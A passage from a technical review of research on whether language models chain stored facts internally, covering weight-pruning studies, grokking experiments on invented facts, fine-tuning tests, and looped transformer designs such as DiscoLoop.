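The largest gain on CounterFact came from keeping only the strongest 1% of the parts of a matrix in GPT-J's last feed-forward block. Most of the facts the model newly got right seldom appear in its training text. Before the change, it often answered these questions with a word such as "the". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the weaker parts, the model produced either common words or wrong answers of the right type. So LASER seems mostly to remove interference with stored facts rather than the facts themselves.

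HotpotQA is the closest of these tests to composed questions. One example asks for the current members of the heavy metal band that wrote the music for a certain musical, so the model has to identify the band first. Accuracy hardly changed, even though the best setting for GPT-J removed 90% of the parts of a matrix in the last block. This gives little support to the idea that weak parts of late feed-forward matrices suppress latent reasoning, but it doesn't establish that composed answers are stored elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues searched for the most helpful setting, so their results don't show how much damage other deletions would do. They also didn't filter out questions that a model could answer through a shortcut, and they didn't test arithmetic.

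### Simple associations in feed-forward blocks

In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) studied why removing feed-forward weights might help. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences in which a trigger token was followed half the time by the correct token for that sequence and otherwise by a meaningless token that was the same in every sequence. To predict the correct token, the model had to look back at what had followed the trigger earlier, whereas it needed only a fixed association with the trigger to predict the meaningless one.

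The model learned the fixed association first and stored it mainly in the second feed-forward block. When the researchers removed that block, the model gave the correct token a probability of about 98%. They also proved that in the first training step of a simplified model, the feed-forward layer can learn the association from a number of examples that hardly depends on the vocabulary size $N$, while attention needs a number proportional to $N$. This is a reason to expect simple associations to end up in feed-forward weights.

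Chen, Bruna and Bietti found a similar pattern in Pythia-1B. Given "Madrid is located in", the model assigned a probability of 49.9% to "the" and 7.9% to "Spain". After LASER, the probabilities were 2.7% and 30.0%. But the original model continued the sentence with "the north of Spain", so it could already produce the correct country. Some of the improvement on single facts may therefore come from changing how a model begins its answer. They point out that ending the prompt with "in the country of" would also produce "Spain".

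LASER's effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that models solve in writing, depended on how many solved examples the prompt contained. With one example, accuracy rose from 56.0% to 66.1% for Microsoft's Phi-3 and from 44.7% to 46.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. With the usual eight, accuracy fell from 82.7% to 82.3% for Phi-3 and from 56.0% to 53.8% for Llama. The researchers didn't test composed factual questions.

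Their distinction also differs from the one between shortcuts and chaining. They define a distributional association as a prediction that depends only on the last token, and they treat recalling a single fact as reasoning because it combines a subject with a relation, so a stored link that responds to both "Eiffel Tower" and "capital" would also count as reasoning. They note that distributional associations could be defined more broadly to cover information that attention has already brought to the last token, which would include such a link, but their experiments concern much simpler associations.

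### Removing weights that few examples use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate weights that a model uses for many texts from weights it uses for only a few. They relied on curvature, which measures how sharply the model's prediction error rises when its weights move in a given direction. Each memorised passage is sensitive to small weight changes in its own direction, but that direction looks almost flat when curvature is averaged over a large amount of text.

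Suppose 1,000 memorised passages each have a curvature of 10 in a direction that no other passage uses. Averaged over all the passages, the curvature in each of these directions is $10/1{,}000 = 0.01$. A direction that all 1,000 passages use, with a curvature of 1 for each, has an average of 1. Removing the directions with the lowest average curvature would therefore delete the memorised passages and keep what they share.

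Calculating the curvature for every combination of weights would be impractical, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation. For a weight matrix with inputs $a$ and gradients $g$ at its output, it is

$$F_W \approx G \otimes A, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^{\top}], \quad A = \mathbb{E}[a a^{\top}]$$

The estimated curvature for each pair of an output direction from $G$ and an input direction from $A$ is the product of their eigenvalues (the sizes of those directions in $G$ and $A$). The researchers kept the highest-curvature pairs that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and removed the rest. They did this to two matrices in each feed-forward block in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers.

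Before the change, the model could continue 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards it managed 3.4%. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the deletion did some general damage. The effects on other abilities varied widely:

| Type of task | Share of original accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
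| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. This could mean that models memorise sums, or that exact calculation depends on specialised weights that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues say they can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

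Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% of its original value for companies' chief executives but hardly changed for countries' largest cities. LASER had the opposite effect, helping mainly with rare facts. The two methods remove different directions. Sharma and colleagues also chose the settings that most improved each task, whereas Merullo and colleagues chose theirs to suppress recitation. Removing the "weak" parts of a feed-forward block can therefore either expose or destroy rare facts.

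The table does not show that latent reasoning over stored facts survives the deletion of memorised answers, because the logic tasks supply the information a model needs. Latent reasoning over stored facts requires at least two recalls. If each recall succeeded 74–86% as often as before, independently of the other, both would succeed only 55–74% as often. A stored link from the first entity directly to the answer needs one recall, so it might survive better, or worse if it is as fragile as a rare fact. Merullo and colleagues' main results include no composed questions answered from memory. A useful test would compare composed questions whose first entity and answer often appear together with ones where they never do, matched for how well the model still recalls each single fact after the deletion.

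*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) traces how memorised text builds up during training in Pythia models, using passages the models had seen many times and passages they had seen rarely. The lower layers were the most involved in both memorising and forgetting. Changing a small set of influential parameters could remove memorised passages from the finished model. Merullo and colleagues had edited much higher layers, so the two studies point to different parts of the network. Both concern passages that a model repeats from its training text, and a stored link between two names could behave differently.

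## Training models on invented facts

Nobody outside a company can list everything its model was trained on, so a right answer about real facts could always have come from memory. Researchers can rule this out by training a model on invented facts. They write every training example, so they know whether any example links the first entity to the final answer, how often each fact appears, and whether it ever appears in a composed question.

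Some researchers train small transformers from scratch on invented facts alone, which gives them complete control over what the model knows. Others fine-tune an existing language model on a few hundred invented facts, which lets them test models much closer to the ones people use.

### Memorising first, chaining much later

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* used a design that several later studies copied. The researchers created 2,000 entities and linked each one to others at random through 20 relations, which gave 40,000 single facts. During training, the model saw 5% of these, the *isolated* facts, only as plain statements. The researchers chained the other 95%, the *combined* facts, into two-hop questions, then trained the model on some of these questions and kept others for testing. Because the links are random, no simpler fact gives the same answer, unlike in the Eiffel Tower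 example, where the tower's city does.

An 8-layer model took about 14,000 training steps to get more than 99% of its training examples right, including the composed ones. Up to that point it had never answered more than 9.2% of the new composed questions correctly, so it had mostly memorised the composed answers. As the researchers kept training it on the same examples, its accuracy on new questions kept rising, and approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps as it had taken to fit the training set. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

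The training set had 40,000 single facts and 273,600 composed questions, or 7.2 for each fact used in them. At 512 examples per step, the model had gone through the whole set about 23 times when it finished memorising, and more than 1,100 times when it could chain nearly everything. The ability to chain facts rose over hundreds of thousands of steps in this experiment, although Pan and colleagues describe such shifts as sudden phase transitions.

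The hidden states are consistent with this explanation. Throughout the second phase, the logit lens showed the bridge entity in the layer 5 hidden state at the first relation. Changing that hidden state hardly affected the answer at the start of the phase, but affected it much more as training continued. The researchers infer that the early model went straight from the first entity and the two relations to the answer. This is an unusually clear example of a memorised shortcut in the strict sense, because the model could recall both single facts and had the bridge entity in its hidden states, but its answer barely depended on that entity.

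### Why chaining can overtake memorising

The researchers explain the delay as a competition between two circuits, or sets of connected weights, that fit the training data equally well. The memorising circuit stores every single fact and every composed answer. The chaining circuit stores the single facts, plus the second copy described earlier for those that serve as second hops. With $F$ single facts and $\phi$ composed training questions per fact, the number of items each must store is roughly

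$$N_{\text{memorise}} = F(1 + \phi), \qquad N_{\text{chain}} \le 2F$$

At $\phi = 7.2$, memorising takes about four times as much storage as chaining. The model learned the memorising circuit first, but training included weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step and so favours solutions that need less storage. Over time, this moved the model towards chaining.

Three predictions follow from this account, and the experimental results matched all of them. Raising $\phi$ should speed up the change from memorising to chaining, because memorising then takes more storage while chaining doesn't. At $\phi = 18$, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished fitting the training set. Adding entities while keeping $\phi$ fixed should make no difference, and it made none, although earlier explanations of grokking had focused on the total amount of data.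 Stronger weight decay should also make chaining emerge earlier, and it did.

Johnston and colleagues' second experiment shows that models don't always end up with the more efficient circuit, since theirs kept memorised answers that chaining would have made unnecessary. Spare capacity may explain part of the difference between their models and the 8-layer model. The 8-layer model's layers have about 57 million parameters, and at 2 bits per parameter, fewer than 2 million would hold all the single facts and composed answers. That left room for the chaining circuit alongside the memorised answers, whereas Johnston and colleagues' models seem to have had no spare capacity.

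Even after 2 million steps, the model could not answer questions that chained two isolated facts. Results on a different task suggest that the difficulty is retrieving facts in sequence. The researchers taught a model the attributes of 1,000 entities, such as their ages, and had it say which of two entities had the higher value. This also takes two facts, but the lower layers can retrieve both at once because neither retrieval depends on the other. The model learned to do this task even with isolated facts. Gemini 3 Pro showed a similar contrast, as it was much more reliable at adding two remembered numbers than at looking up an element by their sum.

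### Which hop needs composed training

A question can also mix the two kinds of fact. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-layer model on the same kind of data and tested all four combinations, with about 2,000 to 3,000 questions for each:

| First hop | Second hop | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Combined fact | Combined fact | Rises to 100% after the model has memorised the training set |
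| Isolated fact | Combined fact | Rises later, and less completely |
| Combined fact | Isolated fact | Stays near chance |
| Isolated fact | Isolated fact | Stays near chance |

A model can use a fact it has seen only as a plain statement for the first hop of reasoning, but not for the second.

In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) had already found this pattern and narrowed down its cause. They removed some facts from the second hop of all composed training questions but kept them in the first. The model then failed on new questions that needed those facts as the second hop, while its accuracy on other questions didn't change. A fact must therefore appear as the second hop in some composed training questions before the model can use it that way in new ones. Johnston and colleagues found the same requirement in their larger sets of invented people.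 Facts that appeared more often as second hops also became usable earlier.

When Ye and colleagues trained a model on composed questions alone, without plain statements, it still learned to answer new composed questions, but took much longer. The success with isolated first hops appeared when 80% of the facts were combined, but not when 50% or 30% were.

For the Eiffel Tower question, this means a model could read "The capital of France is Paris" thousands of times and still be unable to use that fact as a second hop. It would also need training text in which getting from a description of France to Paris helps predict the next word.

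### When a bridge entity becomes usable

Zhang and colleagues used activation patching to see what changes inside the model when it starts to generalise. They paired a composed question with a single fact that led to the same bridge entity from a different starting point. For example, the question might start from the Eiffel Tower and the single fact from the Louvre, with France as the bridge entity. They copied the layer 5 hidden state from the single fact into the composed question, at the token for the first relation. If the model represents France the same way in both cases, it should still answer correctly.

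Early in training, this patch usually broke the answer. Patches from combined facts began to work as accuracy rose on questions made of two combined facts. Patches from isolated facts began to work later, as accuracy rose on questions that started from an isolated fact. Random noise in the same place also broke the answer, so the model was using that hidden state. The researchers also replaced the hidden state at the second relation with one from a question with a different answer, to check that the answer wasn't already present there.

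Ye and colleagues used a more demanding test. They moved the bridge entity's hidden state into a question with a different second relation, and counted a success only if the model combined the entity with the new relation. If they moved the state for France into a question about a country's language, for example, the model had to answer "French". This almost never worked while the model was memorising, but it worked later, mainly in the middle layers at the first relation.

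They also measured how often the logit lens could read the bridge entity there in each phase of training:

| Source of the bridge entity | While memorising | After learning to chain combined facts | After learning to start from isolated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined fact | 92.1% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Isolated fact | 67.7% | 81.3% | 99.8% |

The lens recovered the bridge entity in 92.1% of cases before the model could chain facts. This isn't surprising, because while the model processes the first relation it has no information about whether a second follows, as with LLaMA 2 7B at "Mozart's mother". The table is strong evidence that recovering the bridge entity doesn't show that a model is chaining facts, because the researchers knew what this model could and couldn't do.

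As the model learned to chain facts, its hidden states for the same bridge entity became more similar across questions. Ye and colleagues consider this consistency necessary but not sufficient for chaining, since in larger models and on three-hop questions it emerged well before accuracy rose.

A consistent bridge entity doesn't help if the upper layers can't use it. Zhang and colleagues proposed that training on single facts teaches those layers only to turn an already retrieved answer into output. To test this, they fitted one linear map from the layer 5 hidden state to the final hidden state. The map predicted the final state almost perfectly on new single-fact examples but much less accurately on composed questions, as expected if the upper layers still had to combine the bridge entity with the second relation.

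The linear fit describes only what the upper layers do with single facts, which may not be all they could do. The experiments that repaired the failure are better evidence. It helped to train the upper layers further on facts in hidden-state form, or to make them share weights with the lower layers in a looped design.

### How much training longer chains need

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how many composed questions a model needs for longer chains. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on 500 invented people with 20 relations, using questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" Accuracy on new questions depended on the number of composed questions in training:

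| Composed training questions | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 99.9% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 100,000 | – | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 200,000 | – | 94.6% | 3.7% |
| 400,000 | – | 100% | 4.0% |
| 1,000,000 | – | – | 6.3% |
| 2,000,000 | – | – | 100% |

Each extra hop required about ten times as many training questions, but the number of possible questions grew faster, from 40,000 with two hops to 800,000 with three and 16 million with four. The share of possible questions that sufficed therefore fell from 50% to 25% and then to 12.5%. These thresholds are rough because the researchers tried only a few training sizes.

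The amount of training data needed depends mainly on the number of ways to combine relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the model learned four-hop questions from the smallest training set. A model trained on two-hop questions before longer ones needed 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped only a little. The training data of large models presumably contains many more short chains than long ones, so the figures for training on a single length may overstate how much data they need.

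Activation patching on the four-hop model showed the hops in order, with the first bridge entity mattering most in the lowest layer and later ones mattering in higher layers. Yao and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the number of layers $L$ needed for $k$ hops:

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

where $p$ is the number of bits per number, $d$ is the length of the hidden state and $H$ is the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that attention doesn't depend on the starting entity. For a model of this size with 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the theorem puts no practical limit on four-hop chains. The patching results are the real evidence that each hop uses its own layers.

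### Shortcuts that are not stored answers

A model can avoid intermediate steps without memorising anything. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer model on arithmetic problems of one to five steps, in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. They used arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps every number small, and tested the model on problems that didn't repeat calculations from training.

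When the steps always appeared in the order of calculation, the model solved 100% of new problems. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones, although it had never trained on problems that long. Patching showed that the model computed each intermediate result and passed it on. Accuracy collapsed when the researchers limited attention to the tokens of the current step, and recovered when the model could also attend to the end of the previous step.

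A model trained on problems with their steps in shuffled order got only about 40% of five-step problems right. Its accuracy depended on whether any step subtracted a variable. In the problem $m = 16 - 5$, $z = m - 11$, $b = z + 22$, a model can ignore the variables and string the numbers together, because $16 - 5 - 11 + 22$ gives the right answer, 22. If the second step is $z = 11 - m$ instead, the answer is still 22, but stringing the numbers together gives $16 - 5 + 11 + 22 = 44$. On five-step problems in their natural order, the model was right 92% of the time when no step subtracted a variable, 20% when one did and 4% when two did, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

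The model computes its answer from the numbers in the prompt, so this shortcut isn't memorised. But it illustrates a useful test, choosing questions where the shortcut and the full calculation give different answers. Lin and colleagues applied this test to GPT-4o on three-step problems without written reasoning. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% as the number of subtracted variables rose from zero to two. GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. These results are consistent with a shortcut, though GPT-4o might also have found subtracting a variable harder. Subtraction isn't necessarily harder for a model, since the accuracy of the small model trained on ordered steps hardly depended on subtracted variables.

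### Teaching new facts to existing models

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned four existing language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of invented facts. In one pair, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers wrote each fact in 30 wordings. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included a question that combined the two facts, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without written steps. The researchers saved the combined questions about the other 243 pairs for testing.

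The models learned the individual facts and did well on the test questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two open models, the prediction error for the right cities was about the same as for cities shuffled among the questions, so there was no sign of even partial success.

We would expect this from the small-model experiments, because both facts in each of the 243 test pairs are isolated, and small models also fail on such pairs. The training set also puts little pressure on a model to chain facts, since each bridge person appears in only one composed question. Memorising the 450 answers therefore takes no more space than storing the 450 birthplaces a second time. The researchers mention the low ratio of composed questions to single facts as a limitation.

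In one of two attempts to help Llama 3 8B, they trained the marriages into the first 12 or so of its 32 layers and the birthplaces into the next 12, the right order for chaining. If the order of storage were the only problem, the model should have answered about half of the questions even without this help, because facts placed at random would be in the right order half the time. It still failed, which counts against the simplest version of the storage explanation. However, the birthplace questions named Hay in the text, so they may not have taught the higher layers to start from a hidden state produced by "Russ's spouse", which is the mismatch Zhang and colleagues describe.

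In the other attempt, they added a training penalty that pushed a layer 10 hidden state towards the bridge person. The model learned this for the training questions but not for the test questions. It seems to have memorised the bridge person for each training question instead of learning to look the person up.

#### One new fact and one old one

The results changed when only the first fact was new. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on invented people with real attributes, such as Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, whose favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked who created her favourite language, which requires knowing that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of invented facts and 63 types of question, the model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. Without writing out intermediate steps, it correctly answered about 20% of the questions that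 combined the two.

No training text could have linked Nadia to Odersky, so a memorised shortcut can't explain these answers. The researchers call the result definitive evidence of latent reasoning. The intermediate step may still be imprecise, because fine-tuning might associate Nadia with a loose cluster of things related to Scala, as may happen with universities and national anthems. Even so, the model must be using something it learned about Scala.

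The researchers found the difference surprising. They suggest that models fail on two new facts because fine-tuning represents Hay in a form suited to being an output, not to starting another lookup, but they acknowledge that this doesn't explain why models succeed when one of the facts is old. The small-model results provide a possible explanation. If the pretraining text (the large body of text a model learns from first) had already used the creator of Scala as a second hop, then only the first hop was learned in isolation, and small models can learn to combine facts in that case. This would also explain the low score, because many of the real facts may never have been used as second hops.

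The experiment follows an earlier design by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (2025). They argue that models learn during pretraining the mechanisms for drawing consequences from new facts, so fine-tuning only has to supply the facts. Their results involve a single type of link, such as person to city, so *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* used 17 types.

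#### Two facts in the same document

Llama 3 8B could also answer some composed questions about two invented facts if both had appeared in the same training document. Adding unrelated text between the facts could lower its accuracy. The model may have been chaining the facts, but it could equally have memorised a shortcut. When a document says that Russ is married to Hay and then that Hay was born in Showing, "Russ" comes before "Showing" and helps to predict it. The model can learn that link directly, as the researchers themselves suggest. When the facts are in separate documents, "Russ" never helps to predict "Showing".

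The experiment therefore controls the co-occurrence that Ju and colleagues counted in Wikipedia. The same model, taught the same two facts, answered correctly only when the names appeared in the same document. To find out whether the model combined the facts or used a memorised shortcut, researchers could edit Hay's birthplace afterwards and see whether the answer about Russ's spouse changed.

#### Composed examples for some people and not others

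Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, studied invented people described in ordinary sentences. During pretraining, only some of these people appeared in examples that combined facts. The model recalled single facts with 97% accuracy but still failed to combine them to answer questions such as when someone's closest friend was born. The researchers tried nine ways of adding combined examples to the training text, which helped with new questions about the people in those examples but never with questions about the others. This extends the small-model finding from strings of symbols to natural language, and it suggests that a model learns to chain facts for particular entities rather than as a general skill.

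### Two hops over facts stated in the prompt

If missing copies of facts in the upper layers were the whole problem, a model should answer two-hop questions easily when the prompt states both facts. Allen-Zhu (2026) tested this in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* as part of a comparison of 64 models, which he trained from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of web text. The models had 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and included transformers and several designs that replace attention with a fixed-size memory.

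Each prompt listed three people with their birth years, then three more people, each described as born in the same year as one of the first three. The model had to complete a sentence with the birth year of someone in the second group. For example, if Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann, the answer for Bob is 1987. The names and years were random, so memorised facts couldn't help, and choosing one of the three years at random would be right 33.3% of the time.

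Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did noticeably better than chance, at about 50%. A model would get this score if it worked out a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest ($0.25 + 0.75/3 = 0.5$). Most of the advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. The other models stayed within 5 points of chance. On a similar task that stated the required year directly, every model scored at least 99.1% without the unrelated text, so the difficulty came from the extra hop.

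These results show that storage isn't the only obstacle, because models of this size can also fail to learn how to pass the result of one lookup to another. The results don't concern memorised facts, however. Allen-Zhu suggests including simple multi-hop examples early in pretraining rather than in later stages.

The finding doesn't extend to the best current models. Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question when the facts were in its prompt. Llama 3 8B, after further training by its developers, also did better than chance when given eleven pairs of invented facts in random order. Its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, was trained on about 15 times as many tokens as the models in Allen-Zhu's main comparison, and the amount of training may matter as much as model size. Each training run for an 8-billion-parameter model cost about $100,000, so Allen-Zhu trained each version only a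 few times, with different learning rates.

### What invented facts imply about natural ones

Random facts have no popular answers to guess and no clusters of related things like those around Cambodia, so they rule out explanations that are hard to exclude with natural facts. When a small model correctly answers new questions about random facts, it has almost certainly chained them.

Small models trained on invented facts get unusually favourable training. They see the same composed questions hundreds of times, with seven or more questions for each fact. Most natural facts probably have far fewer questions each, though nobody seems to have measured this. Many controlled studies also train a model to predict only the answer to each question, whereas language models learn to predict every token.

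Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that this last difference matters. They tested questions whose bridge entity had not appeared in any composed training example. Two versions of a looped model they designed for the task answered nearly all of these questions when trained only on answers. When they trained the model on every token, its accuracy rose and then declined, although it could still recall both facts. They traced the decline to the second hop. Removing the parts of the training signal that depended on the particular training set raised the peak but didn't prevent the decline. If large models behave the same way, longer training may not be enough to make them chain facts reliably. Yao and colleagues trained on every token and reached 100%, but their test questions drew on facts that had very probably been used in the same positions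 during training.

Fine-tuning experiments, by contrast, may underestimate what models can do with natural facts. Hay appears in only two facts, each worded from templates, while France appears in an enormous number of facts, as subject or object, and in many passages that combine several of them. A model therefore has much more opportunity to develop a consistent representation of France, which was associated with success in small models, and more opportunity to use facts about France as second hops.

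*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) indirectly supports the idea that facts differ in this way. It distinguishes active facts, which help a model generalise, from inert ones, which the model can recall but doesn't build on in a given task. Whether a simple linear method could read a fact from the model before fine-tuning predicted generalisation better than whether the model could recall it. This held after accounting for how often the subject appeared in text. The tests involved statistical guesses about new relations rather than two-hop questions, so the result may not apply to chaining.

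The age and size of the fine-tuned models also matter. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o both date from 2024, and later models can chain natural facts through numbers that no text is likely to have linked. Failure to combine two invented facts therefore isn't a general limit of transformers. But the later successes don't refute the rule that a fact must first serve as a second hop in training, because pretraining text may have used the well-known facts in those tests that way many times. Ye and colleagues regard their own results as preliminary guidance, since large models hold much richer knowledge that probably interacts differently.

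A stronger test would add invented people and places to the pretraining text of a large model. Researchers could vary how many different facts mention each of them, and separately vary whether any passage uses those facts as second hops. If the model could chain facts that had appeared only as plain statements, though in many contexts, the rule from small models would not hold at scale.

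## Models that can consult the same feed-forward layers twice

An ordinary transformer that identifies France too late can't go back to an earlier layer that stores the country's capital. A looped transformer sends its hidden states through the same layers again, so it has a second chance to retrieve "Paris". If models fail to chain facts because the second fact is stored in too early a layer, looping should help. It should also reduce the need to memorise composed answers, because one copy of each single fact would be enough.

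### What looping adds

Let $f_\theta$ be the stack of layers and $W$ the matrix that holds one vector for each word. For an input $x$, a transformer with $K$ loops computes

$$H^{(0)} = W[x], \qquad H^{(k+1)} = f_\theta\big(H^{(k)}\big), \qquad k = 0, \dots, K-1$$

and scores each possible next word by multiplying the final hidden states $H^{(K)}$ by $W^\top$. With $K = 1$, this is an ordinary transformer. Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and four loops, so each token passes through 192 layers of computation that share the weights of 48. Looping saves memory for weights, but it doesn't save computation compared with 192 separate layers.

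Looping doesn't let a model store more facts. Massoli and colleagues trained small models with one, four and eight loops, and models of the same size memorised about the same number of bits however often they looped. If a looped model chains facts better than a single-pass model of the same size, it probably makes better use of the facts it has stored.

A looped model also has more depth, which could help by itself. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, found that a model with $k$ layers and $L$ loops nearly matches one with $kL$ separate layers on problems such as addition. These problems take many steps but don't require facts about the world. A fair test of the storage explanation therefore compares a looped model with an unlooped one of equal depth. If the looped model does better despite having fewer distinct weights, depth alone can't be the reason.

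### Reading a looped model halfway through

Fu and colleagues made this comparison in July 2026. They used two separate sets of 500 invented entities, with 5,000 single facts per set and the same 50 relations in both. The model trained on every single fact, but its 10,000 composed training questions came only from the first set, so facts from the second set appeared only in isolation. The researchers gave the model two loops, one for each hop.

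To find out what each loop contributed, they applied the output matrix to the hidden states after the first loop, as the logit lens does:

| Question | Right after one loop | Right after both loops |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts | 100% | 100% |
| Composed questions from training | 8.8% | 100% |
| New composed questions, combined facts | 0.9% | 71.1% |
| New composed questions, isolated facts | 0.0% | 8.3% |

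After one loop, the model can recall all the individual facts but gives few of the composed answers it has trained on. Fu and colleagues conclude that it doesn't memorise those answers as shortcuts and that the second loop chains the facts. For most questions, the first column rules out direct links that work in a single pass. But a model could memorise a composed answer in a form that takes both loops to retrieve, and the 29-point gap between trained questions and new ones about the same facts suggests that it learned something specific to the trained questions, which could be some memorised answers or just better handling of bridge entities in familiar combinations.

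Early in training, the model memorised composed answers. It answered all the composed training questions correctly after one loop, but almost no new ones after two. Its one-loop accuracy then collapsed just as its accuracy on new questions rose. Fu and colleagues think that losing the one-loop answers forces the model to use the second loop. The timing also fits the reverse explanation, that the second loop starts to supply the answers and training then stops preserving the stored links.

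The unlooped model had the same depth and twice as many distinct layers, but it answered fewer than 20% of new questions about combined facts and essentially none about isolated facts. Learning to chain facts would have saved space, since 10,000 composed answers take about twice as much space as a second copy of the 5,000 facts behind them. Like the models that Johnston and colleagues trained on people with four relations, it learned the solution that takes more space. Sharing weights made a large difference, but even the looped model failed on most questions about isolated facts.

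### A readable bridge entity in the wrong form

The looped model found the bridge entity even when it failed to answer correctly. After the first loop, the logit lens gave the right bridge entity a probability of essentially 100% at the token for the first relation, for both combined and isolated facts. The second fact was stored in the same layers, which could recall every individual fact in one pass.

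The problem was that the layers receive clean word vectors in the first loop, such as the vector for "France", but in the second they receive a hidden state that mixes the bridge entity, France, with much other information. The cosine similarity between this state and the bridge entity's word vector was only 0.33 for combined facts and 0.27 for isolated ones.

A small example shows how the lens can give a word a high probability at such a low similarity. Suppose the vector for "France" is $(1, 0, 0)$, the vector for "Italy" is $(0, 1, 0)$, and the hidden state is $(10, 0, 30)$. The scores are 10 for "France" and 0 for "Italy", so the lens gives "France" a probability above 99.99%. But the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the "France" vector is only $10/\sqrt{10^2 + 30^2} = 0.32$, because the hidden state's largest component, 30, affects neither score. The second loop receives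 the whole vector as input, including that component.

Fu and colleagues tested this explanation by cleaning up the hidden state between the loops, without any further training. If $b$ is the word that the lens ranks first at the first relation, they replaced the hidden state $h$ there with

$$(1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\text{Norm}(W[b])$$

where $\text{Norm}$ rescales the word vector. With $\alpha = 0.1$, accuracy on isolated facts rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With $\alpha$ around 0.5, accuracy approached 100% for both kinds of fact. The weights had not changed, so the model already stored nearly everything it needed in a place the second loop could use. This is strong evidence that looping removes the depth problem, and that a second obstacle can hide the benefit. Shi found a similar obstacle in fine-tuned models.

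The mixing step works somewhat like a one-word chain of thought that never leaves the model. Fu and colleagues built a smoother version into a design called DiscoLoop, which adds a blend of word vectors to the hidden state after each loop except the last:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,\text{RMSNorm}\Big(\sum_v p_v(h)\,W[v]\Big)$$

Here $p_v(h)$ is the probability that the model would give word $v$ at that point, and RMSNorm is another rescaling step. If the probability of "France" is close to 1, the blend is almost exactly the vector for "France". DiscoLoop reached near-perfect accuracy on new questions about both kinds of fact. Its accuracy on both had passed 80% soon after a sixth of the training was complete. It also did well on three-hop questions about isolated facts, where the plain looped model failed completely.

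When the facts were written as simple English sentences, DiscoLoop answered about 95% of the new questions about isolated facts. In the main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained their models to predict only the final answer. The near-perfect scores may not carry over to ordinary training, given the decline that Zhang and Chen saw when they trained a looped model on every token. Fu and colleagues also trained three 440-million-parameter models on 20 billion tokens of web and mathematical text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 on seven general benchmarks, against 49.3 for plain looping, but none of these benchmarks tests whether a model chains stored facts.

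### When a stored fact becomes readable

A second loop helps with a second hop only if the model has retrieved the first fact by then. Massoli and colleagues measured this timing in models that had memorised invented biographies. They expressed readability in bits:

$$M(t) = H_0 - \text{CE}(t)$$

where $H_0$ is the information in the answer (7.64 bits for a birthplace chosen from 200 cities) and $\text{CE}(t)$ is the remaining prediction error when a lens reads the hidden state at depth $t$. A score of zero is no better than guessing. The table gives the share of each model's full depth at which facts reached half of their final readability:

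| People memorised | One pass | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 65% | 25% | 23% |
| 50,000 | 83% | 40% | 42% |
| 100,000 | 92% | 65% | 61% |

Unlooped models as deep as the looped ones did even worse, at 81–99%. Looped models therefore expose facts relatively early, although they do so later when they memorise more people.

Full retrieval came much later. With 100,000 people, facts reached 95% of their final readability after 3.8 loops in the four-loop model and 6.7 in the eight-loop model. The eight-loop model did not need the extra loops, since four were enough for the same facts. It seems to have spread retrieval over the available loops because training rewarded only the final answer.

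When Massoli and colleagues instead trained models to give the right answer after every loop, with a separate readout for each, the facts were almost fully readable after the first loop in all eight configurations. Slow retrieval therefore results from how a model is trained and is not inevitable when it stores many facts. Fu and colleagues' model retrieved single facts in one loop without this extra training, perhaps because early retrieval helped it answer its composed questions, or because it had far fewer facts to learn.

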